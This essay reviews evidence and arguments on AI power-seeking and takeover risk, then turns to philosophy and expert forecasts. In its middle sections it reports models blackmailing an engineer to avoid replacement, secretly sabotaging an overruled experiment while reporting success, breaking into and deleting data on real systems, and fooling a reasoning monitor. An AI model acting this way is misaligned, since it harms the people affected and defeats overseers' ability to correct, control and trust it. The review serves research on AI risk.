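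Masumori and Ikegami regard the attacks as evidence that the models absorbed a genuine survival instinct from human writing. They think GPT-4o attacked less in the game because it no longer took the danger seriously. But GPT-4o may just have been continuing the kind of story the instructions suggested. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so the drop from 83% to 17% may be a drop from five attacks to one. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

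In another test, the agents had to cross a strip of lethal poison to fetch treasure. Four models, including GPT-4o, went ahead in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the reluctant models put survival before their task. But a dead agent can't bring back treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might hesitate too.

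### Agents that share a budget

People are already giving agents more ordinary work, where each agent serves a different person but all share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. It tested five recent models in four settings: an overnight computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and shared orders and bookings.

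In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs, and the computing budget was too small to run every job. In one scenario, the jobs needed almost three times the computing available. Agents could stop or shrink each other's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

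Runs in which agents interfered usually produced more valuable work overall than runs in which they didn't, though the interference harmed the users who lost their jobs. The restrained Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone.

As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all also fell, from 66% to 10%. In the simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. When the facts about each patient arrived in several calls, a single agent succeeded for 85% of patients and Opus 5 teams for 70%. Many of the teams' other patients got a later appointment, even though an agent often had all the information it needed to see that they couldn't wait.

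Simple fixes worked well. Across all the clinic scenarios, instructions that included a firm rule to book urgent patients the same day raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 70% to 95%. In the group orders and bookings, agents often committed before reading messages from the others. When Paliskara and colleagues made them read first, the Opus 5 agents honoured the request they had ignored in 73% of the runs that had previously failed. This kind of harm is serious for the person who misses an appointment, but people can find the cause and correct it.

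A Claude model judged which interference lacked consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. Lampinen works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the other two researchers did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.

Identical agents can also waste a resource by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could together complete eight jobs if at least six sent a request to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups running a model called Sol sent every request to A and completed only six jobs. Giving each agent a different number helped nine groups complete all eight jobs. Karnofsky's argument about AI systems defeating humanity assumes that a huge number of copies would work together. This small test suggests that identical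 copies may need some way to divide the work, although more capable systems might easily find one.

### Blackmail in 2025, sabotage in 2026

The best-known tests put a model in a fictional company and gave it a reason to act against its employer. In Anthropic's tests in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an office assistant and read in emails that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Real.gr's *AI μοντέλο απείλησε τον μηχανικό ότι θα αποκαλύψει την κρυφή του σχέση*, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs when its replacement shared its values, and more often when the replacement didn't. It tried milder methods first, such as emailing pleas to senior staff.

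Later that year, Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study found that models from several companies would take harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, and reports that newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, Claude was partly imitating fiction, but the blackmail would have harmed a real engineer just as much.

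Newer models fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional training experiment designed to remove an AI's ability to report on its own inner states. Before the experiment, the model had objected that the AI would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, and its manager had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment do nothing, reported success and admitted this only when the manager asked direct questions. It gained no money or computing power, but it overrode a decision that people were entitled to make.

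Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a ranking. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to provoke them in some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of that model's 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so whether it mentioned a test made little visible difference.

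A model can also do harm by obeying. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing start-up hide from 11 investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a second run, it warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

At least one AI agent has tried to coerce a real person. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free software project. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

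### Outside systems entered during tests

AI companies test their models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth case in August. In all four, Claude was told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

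| Model | What it did | Damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems when it couldn't reach its target | Unauthorised access | The model tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | It copied several hundred rows of data and deleted some records | It recognised in every run that the company was real, but carried on |
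| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | The software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered one security company's database | The repository removed the software within about an hour |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Unauthorised access | It stopped when it realised that the target was real |

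Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. It notified the organisations affected. When it published its July report, it was helping two of them repair the damage and still trying to reach the third. Repairs can close a security hole or restore a deleted record, but they can't make copied data private again.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up, which had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company gave Congress a similar explanation and later walked it back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

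The company reached this view by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident. When fresh copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The company also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software. Clearer signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with publishing about as often as before.

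Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. Reminding it to stay within the exercise usually stopped it too. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since. A model that responds this way is better than one that resists correction, but someone has to notice the problem and intervene at the right moment.

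### Recklessness or power-seeking?

Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. Recklessness therefore better explains their actions. But they gained access and information in ways their designers never intended, which is power-seeking on a small scale. Mythos 5 also tried to obtain money because it needed a phone number to open an account, but it failed and found a free alternative.

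This fits the theory that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals. The damage stayed small partly because the exercises had a definite end point. A system with an open-ended task, such as increasing a company's profits, could always find a use for more money or access, and recklessness alone might lead it to go much further than these systems did.

The Hugging Face incident involved behaviour that Anthropic didn't find in its own cases. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, reports that the agents secretly communicated through message boards and covered up cheating. But it says there is little evidence that they acted of their own volition, and that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. People affected by such an attack would have little reason to care whether the agents acted of their own volition, except as a clue to whether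 the agents would stop.

A reported case from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, looks more like resource acquisition. While developers were training an agent called ROME, it diverted some of their computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. They discovered this through security alerts. The damage was lost computing time and higher bills for the developers. There is no sign that ROME planned to spend the cryptocurrency. Agents in training also try many actions that turn out to serve no purpose, so the mining is weak evidence of a lasting desire for wealth.

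### False tips and government forms

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty connection can't explain that case.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, many of them run by government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) also reports that models twice obtained public data without paying the usual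 fee, and that another case exposed a flaw in a university's online tool.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. Getting paid data without paying is a very minor form of resource acquisition. Claude gained nothing from the false tip. Its task was to invent and carry out sample activities on randomly chosen web pages, and it came across a police form. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but didn't mention forms.

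The tip could have wasted detectives' time or distressed the victim's family, but the police website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police were angrier about how long it took to tell them. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it more than a week after that.

OpenAI had a more sensitive case. In September it apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal.

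### How far this is from a trillion dollars

None of these incidents threatened anyone's control over the future, and most fall well short of the serious damage that counts as costly harm. If each had cost its victims $10 million, a high estimate, it would take 100,000 of them to reach Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for high-impact power-seeking.

There may have been more incidents than the known ones, however. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search missed the case from January. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's tests, but it isn't evidence about other companies.

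*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. The review relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block it, though it removed nothing.

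If people are safe because the models have limited abilities, that protection lasts only until the models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

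This is also why the small amount of harm so far says little about stronger systems. Imagine that someone puts the chance that future AI systems will be catastrophically dangerous at 10%. If those systems will be safe, today's weaker ones should cause only minor harm. If they will be dangerous, today's should still cause only minor harm, with a probability of, say, 99%, because they can't yet do much more. Seeing only minor harm should therefore lower the estimate from 10% to

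(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.9%

Alarming headlines shouldn't raise the estimate much either. A false police tip, for example, is almost as likely if later systems turn out to be safe. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic said that the October cases had limited impact but that the same behaviour could do far more damage in stronger models.

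The harm a model attempts is more informative than the damage it causes. The trend in these attempts is mixed. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, far more than earlier models such as Opus 4.7 (22%). The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In a separate test of whether models would try to break out of their restricted environment, the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. More capable models are not always more reckless, and better training may partly explain this.

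Training can also make a model more likely to attack other systems. None of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more likely to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

A weakness of these tests is that the two newer models did serious harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. They may behave better when the stakes are real, or they may convince themselves that a real system is fake, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

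Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. When the company later tested its monitoring tools on the incidents, it found that those that block dangerous actions as they happen would have stopped Mythos 5. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

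## Philosophical arguments on whether losing power is itself a catastrophe

Better tests may show how likely AI systems are to take power, but no test can settle how bad it would be for people to lose power and go on living in comfort. Two people could agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to the last premise of his argument, that losing power would be a catastrophe. This is the highest probability he gives any of his six premises, though he adds that he hasn't thought about it very much.

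### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Power over others requires someone to be under it, but the ability to do things can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients gain years in which to do what they like. Bales shows that these two kinds of power are confused in the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one side's gain is always another's loss. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns the ability to do things. So anyone who expects people to lose power has to explain how it would happen, and the explanation depends on what they would lose.

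One possible loss is domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people are dominated whenever someone could control them at will, even if nobody ever does. Bales considers it plausible that AI systems would dominate people in this way, without actually controlling them, if those systems came to run the world's armies and industries.

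AI systems would actively dominate people only if they had something to gain from giving orders, such as people's labour or an end to human interference. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Far stronger systems might have no reason to control people. Even within the zone, force would have to serve the systems better than trade. Bales isn't sure that the zone exists, and AI systems might only pass through it, so active domination could be temporary.

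Incapacitation (losing the capacity to build a good life) and disenfranchisement (humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation) depend more on the systems' goals. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the world's farmland or control of civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could use both. The second system could take the land people live on whether or not it needed or feared them. Bales adds that a great many systems with modest goals could together use up what people need.

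The case for existential risk requires a permanent loss of power that affects nearly everyone. Permanent incapacitation would clearly be bad enough. Potential domination is more likely than incapacitation or disenfranchisement if AI systems become very powerful, but people might hardly notice it from day to day. Disenfranchisement is what writers on AI takeover usually have in mind, and it is the hardest of the three to judge. Thorstad reads Bales as arguing that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, although Bales mostly leaves open how bad they would be. Bales leans towards scepticism about an AI takeover.

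### A comfortable reserve on Earth

Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The systems might leave the Earth to humanity because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that make the planet too dangerous to take.

Vladimir Nesov thinks a future like this is likely if AI companies continue on their present course. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to treat people as farmers treat chickens. If it cared about people even slightly, it could give them very good lives on a tiny share of its resources. Similarly, he argues, if people discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, they probably wouldn't let it die out if saving it was safe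 and took almost no effort.

Suppose such a reserve holds ten billion people at any one time. In another future, humanity decides what happens to the rest of the reachable universe, which has around 10²¹ stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, and settles only one star in a million, with ten billion people at each. People live equally well in both futures, and both last equally long, but the second has 10¹⁵ times as many people.

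How much the reserve has lost depends on how value grows with population. If twice as many good lives are twice as good, the reserve has only one part in 10¹⁵ of the value of the larger future. Bales asks whether morality is "insatiable" in this way, always demanding more resources. If instead each tenfold increase in population adds one unit of value, the reserve has 10 units and the larger future 25, so the reserve keeps 40% of the value. Someone who cares only about how well the average person lives would see no loss.

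But humanity might not use the universe well, and the AI systems would be doing something with it too. Let V be the value of using it as well as possible, h the share of V that humanity would achieve on average, and a the share that AI systems would achieve. By taking over, the AI systems reduce the expected value of the future by

(h − a) × V

The reserve is too small to affect this sum if value grows in proportion to size. A takeover destroys nine-tenths of the value humanity would have achieved if h is 10% and a is 1%, and none of it if both are 10%.

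Carlsmith points out that humanity's potential is hard to define. If it means the best future that remains open, a takeover might not reduce it, because the AI systems would still be able to create a wonderful future, even if they never choose to. If it instead means the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than expected could count as an existential catastrophe. The sum above avoids this problem by comparing two futures in the same universe.

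### Life under AI rule

People on the reserve would have no remedy if their treatment got worse. If there were a 1% chance each century that the AI systems' priorities changed in a way that ruined the reserve, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000. Nesov thinks the systems' slight concern for people could last indefinitely if the systems could prevent their own values from drifting. A reader replied that the balance would be very fragile, because humanity would die out if the systems valued people a little less, and the systems would share real power with people if they valued them a little more.

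Human governments can change for the worse too, but people have some chance of removing them. People also still have a chance to prevent an AI takeover. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could probably work out how to align AI systems given enough time and effort, but warns that building ever more capable and numerous systems without working this out could eventually lead to permanent disempowerment.

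Some people would object to AI rule even if it never harmed them. An adult could live comfortably with parents who control her bank account and can lock her in the house, but who have never refused her anything. She would still lack the independence that most adults want. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should want to avoid this kind of domination by AI, even if the AI never uses its power against them.

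Carlsmith's position is more modest. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but he wants people to choose this deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than lose the choice in a takeover. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build.

On the other side, most people already have very little influence over the course of civilisation. If everyone had an equal share, each person would have about one eight-billionth, and many people live under governments they can't vote out. A nurse who moved to the reserve could still raise children, run for the town council and argue about politics. Bales also notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a democracy's. However, people with little individual influence have won the vote and ended empires by acting together. On the reserve, no movement could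 grow large enough to change anything the AI systems wanted to keep.

Life on the reserve might also be better than life today. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He suggests that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He has in mind a superintelligence that turns out well for people, but one that took over and cared about people only slightly could offer the same medicine. Someone with a fatal illness could easily value that medicine more than a vote.

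### AI successors

In the sum above, a takeover destroys no value if AI systems would use the universe as well as people would. Matthew Barnett, who expects trade between people and AI systems rather than war, thinks they might. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he says that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life on Earth would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced people would carry it on. He compares this to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. If the AI systems' lives were as valuable as ours, he argues, preferring humans would be speciesism, an unjustified bias towards one's own species.

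In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett discusses what the AI systems' minds would have to be like for their future to be good in itself under total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total welfare of all beings. On one version of this view, only conscious beings matter, so the systems would need to be conscious and have more good experiences than bad ones. On another, they would only need to have preferences and get what they want. To match what people could achieve, the systems would also need to create a great many such minds, on purpose or as a by-product.

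Barnett thinks AI consciousness is likely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. So consciousness apparently evolved more than once, and it may arise in any sufficiently complex mind. He also expects systems that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Even a strange goal could bring satisfaction to the AI that holds it, and he considers an AI's wish for a paperclip no less worthy than a person's wish for a luxury watch.

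Barnett also thinks people set a low standard by total utilitarian measures. Few of them are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve wild habitats than cover them with data centres full of happy minds. When people create large numbers of other conscious beings, they usually do so for their own purposes, such as food. He concludes that total utilitarians have no strong reason to prefer a future in which AI systems share human preferences.

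Paul Christiano expects AI systems to care about people at least a little, but he is less optimistic about the future they would build. Some people think of AI systems as humanity's children. Christiano replies, in a passage Barnett quotes, that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise profit. Barnett answers that such a system could still be conscious and enjoy its success. But one contented system running trillions of unconscious machines would create very little welfare for its size. If the machines were conscious, they might live as badly as factory-farmed chickens, because maximising profit doesn't require them to be happy.

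Carlsmith rejects another hope, that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is truly good and pursue it. He argues that an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, or decide to reduce poverty instead. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents would develop similar goals because cooperation benefits them. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much stronger than people, and he notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

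In a discussion of Barnett's later essay, a critic objected that he had offered no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett replied that the AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse, and that people should suspend judgement. But being unsure which future would be better doesn't make their expected values equal. If the AI future had a 90% chance of being worthless and a 10% chance of being twice as good as the human one, its expected value would be a fifth as high. At least some people would also try to fill the universe with good lives, and nobody knows whether any misaligned AI systems would.

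People who would welcome AI successors are now known as "successionists". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", where a former member of Congress protested that he wanted AI to remain a tool. But people would have deliberately designed such a successor to be worthy, so even a convincing case for it would give little reason to expect anything good from a misaligned system that had seized power.

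*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people because AI risk is painful to think about, and they feel better if they can see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

Others deny that the future with the most total welfare must be the best. *Why I am not a successionist* asks readers to imagine chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with how humans evolved from chimp-like ancestors, and its author would prefer a future with our actual descendants in it, even if it had less total welfare. Barnett would call this bias. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether the arguments still sound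 reasonable. But most people think it acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, and they may feel the same about humanity's descendants.

### If missing people are no loss

Nearly all of the difference between the reserve and the larger future consists of people who never come to exist. Some philosophers don't regard this as a loss. Thorstad lists their objections among the ways to reject Carlsmith's last premise, though he doesn't pursue them himself. He cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that the world is no better for containing good lives that would otherwise never have existed. If this is right, a future without all those people has no victims. (Frick still thinks that humanity's survival matters, because he values humanity for its own sake.)

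The view also affects how we should judge the treatment of people born on the reserve. A takeover would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone on the reserve would be someone who would not have existed without the takeover. If their lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off.

Thorstad also cites David Benatar, who has argued that coming into existence is a harm. If our descendants would suffer, it might be better for them never to be born. But this doesn't support having AI successors, because if AI minds could suffer, a civilisation that spread across billions of galaxies might contain far more suffering than humanity ever would.

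Thorstad's other example is that posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Like Barnett's argument, this example depends on what the successors are like.

None of these objections justifies harming living people. If a takeover killed eight billion people who had an average of 40 years left, they would lose 320 billion years of life. Barnett agrees that this would be a tragedy, but he doesn't think it would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. His comparison leaves out the average of 40 years they would otherwise have had.

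Even survivors whom the AI systems treated well would lose the influence they now have, without having agreed to it. Many people also have plans that extend beyond their own lives, such as preserving a language or keeping their country independent, and AI rule could defeat those plans. On these views, a takeover that left people comfortable would still be a serious wrong to eight billion people, but its seriousness wouldn't depend on how many galaxies the AI systems kept.

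### Three standards

The table compares the verdicts on a comfortable reserve and on extinction under three views of what matters: only the interests of people alive now, the future humanity could have built, or the interests of all minds equally.

| Standard | A comfortable reserve | Extinction, with AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Possibly better than today, apart from deaths in the takeover and lost autonomy | A disaster |
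| Humanity's potential | A catastrophe, unless a small civilisation can have most of the value of a vast one | A catastrophe |
| All minds | Depends mainly on the lives of AI systems | Depends mainly on the lives of AI systems, but eight billion people die |

Bostrom uses the first standard and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If the chance of that is x, building it raises life expectancy as long as

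(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. His model doesn't include a takeover with survivors, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose AI systems kill half of all people, as Greenblatt expects, and give the rest 1,400 years each. Life expectancy is then 700 years, far more than 40.

Few people would accept that bargain, perhaps partly because they care more about the near future. Bostrom also considers people who value each year of life 3% less than the year before. With his death rates, a typical life today would be worth about 18 years to them, and life with the new medicine about 33. A 50% chance of 33 years is worth about 16, so they would refuse. They would accept if they expected life after the takeover to be twice as good. These figures leave out any value people place on self-government, or on not being ruled by the systems that had killed half of humanity.

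The second standard supports a long delay. Nesov counts AI systems as part of humanity's future only if people would understand and endorse them on reflection, so he would see a universe full of unwanted AI systems as an almost total loss. He regards even 1,000 years as a short time to wait before building superintelligence. By the earlier estimate, waiting that long would lose humanity access to only about one part in four million of the reachable universe, but everyone alive today would probably be dead by then. Barnett objects that someone who cared mainly about preserving the species would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die in the meantime.

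If all minds matter morally, a future under human control isn't automatically good either. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that people should avoid both creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. They think avoiding both would be extremely hard if people created systems that deserve such consideration. Carlsmith adds that people have very little idea how to tell which systems do.

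Bales considers a society in which humans are far outnumbered by AI systems whose interests matter morally. It might then be fair for the AI systems to have most of the influence, simply because there are more of them. But he says it doesn't follow that people should want such a society now, while they can still decide whether to create those systems.

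## Expert estimates of how bad an AI takeover would be

Some experts have estimated how much harm AI systems would do if they took over. Others have estimated the overall chance of a disaster, which also depends on how likely a takeover is. Suppose one person thinks a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would then have a 50% chance of killing everyone, while another thinks it has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone. Both would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 5%, although they disagree about how deadly a takeover would be.

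### From a trillion dollars of damage to lost control

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together in order, they come to about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The last two numbers, which concern severity, are the chance that a trillion dollars of damage grows into permanent disempowerment and the chance that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Together they imply a 38% chance that damage on that scale would end in existential catastrophe.

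Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. His best guess for the overall probability varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the updated report has no new figures for the individual premises.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their probabilities and those of 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events months or years ahead. The table shows a selection.

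| | Harm grows into permanent disempowerment | Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
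| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, first median | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, final median | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Eleven reviewers separately estimated the probability that serious harm would lead to disempowerment. Their median was 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, but their estimates ranged from below 1% to 95%.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people would get a useful warning. Kokotajlo thinks they might well not get one, and would respond badly if they did. Aschenbrenner thinks people could correct the problem fairly easily, with help from other AI systems and control over computing power, unless capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time.

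Soares gave no figure for this step alone, but he put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 above 77%. He thinks an AI could do enormous damage and still be stopped by people only within a narrow range of ability. If he is right, a trillion-dollar disaster that people recover from is unlikely, because a system able to cause one could probably go much further. One anonymous reviewer gave a similar pattern of answers, putting the chance of damage on that scale at only 10%, but the chance that it would then lead to disempowerment at 90%.

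The reviewers who doubted the last step did so mostly on moral grounds. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems that people failed to correct would probably have values that are only slightly wrong, and might even have better values than humans do. Tarsney finds it plausible that people should have given such systems power anyway. Thorstad accepts the last step almost completely. His total is very low mainly because he doubts that AI systems would be so hard to align and that people would permanently lose power.

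### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions with each other and with others who joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Their final medians were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, all higher than Carlsmith's, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, all much lower than his. The last three medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. So the superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that safe systems of this kind would be hard to build, but much less likely that the consequences would be severe.

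Their answers to the last premise suggest that some may have misread it. In the first round, 11 of the 20 clear numerical answers were 75% or higher, and seven were 20% or lower. One superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would be an existential catastrophe. That forecaster might have had moral reasons for the answer, but might also have forgotten to assume that the disempowerment had happened.

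The totals are hard to interpret too. The final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while the median answer for the whole argument was 1%. A group's medians don't have to multiply to its median overall estimate, but some individual answers are also inconsistent. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 15%.

Carlsmith warned that splitting an argument into many steps can distort the result. People may be reluctant to say they are nearly certain of anything, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can give a three-step argument a probability of up to 73%, but a ten-step argument no more than 35%. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. When he reduced the argument to three premises, he again got about 5%,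 but he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Deaths if AI systems take over

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates that if an AI takeover happened, about half of everyone alive would die and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. The estimate of half is an average over many possible outcomes, not necessarily the death toll he thinks most likely. He also counts some things as death that most people wouldn't, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent until they were effectively a different person.

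His estimate has three parts:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
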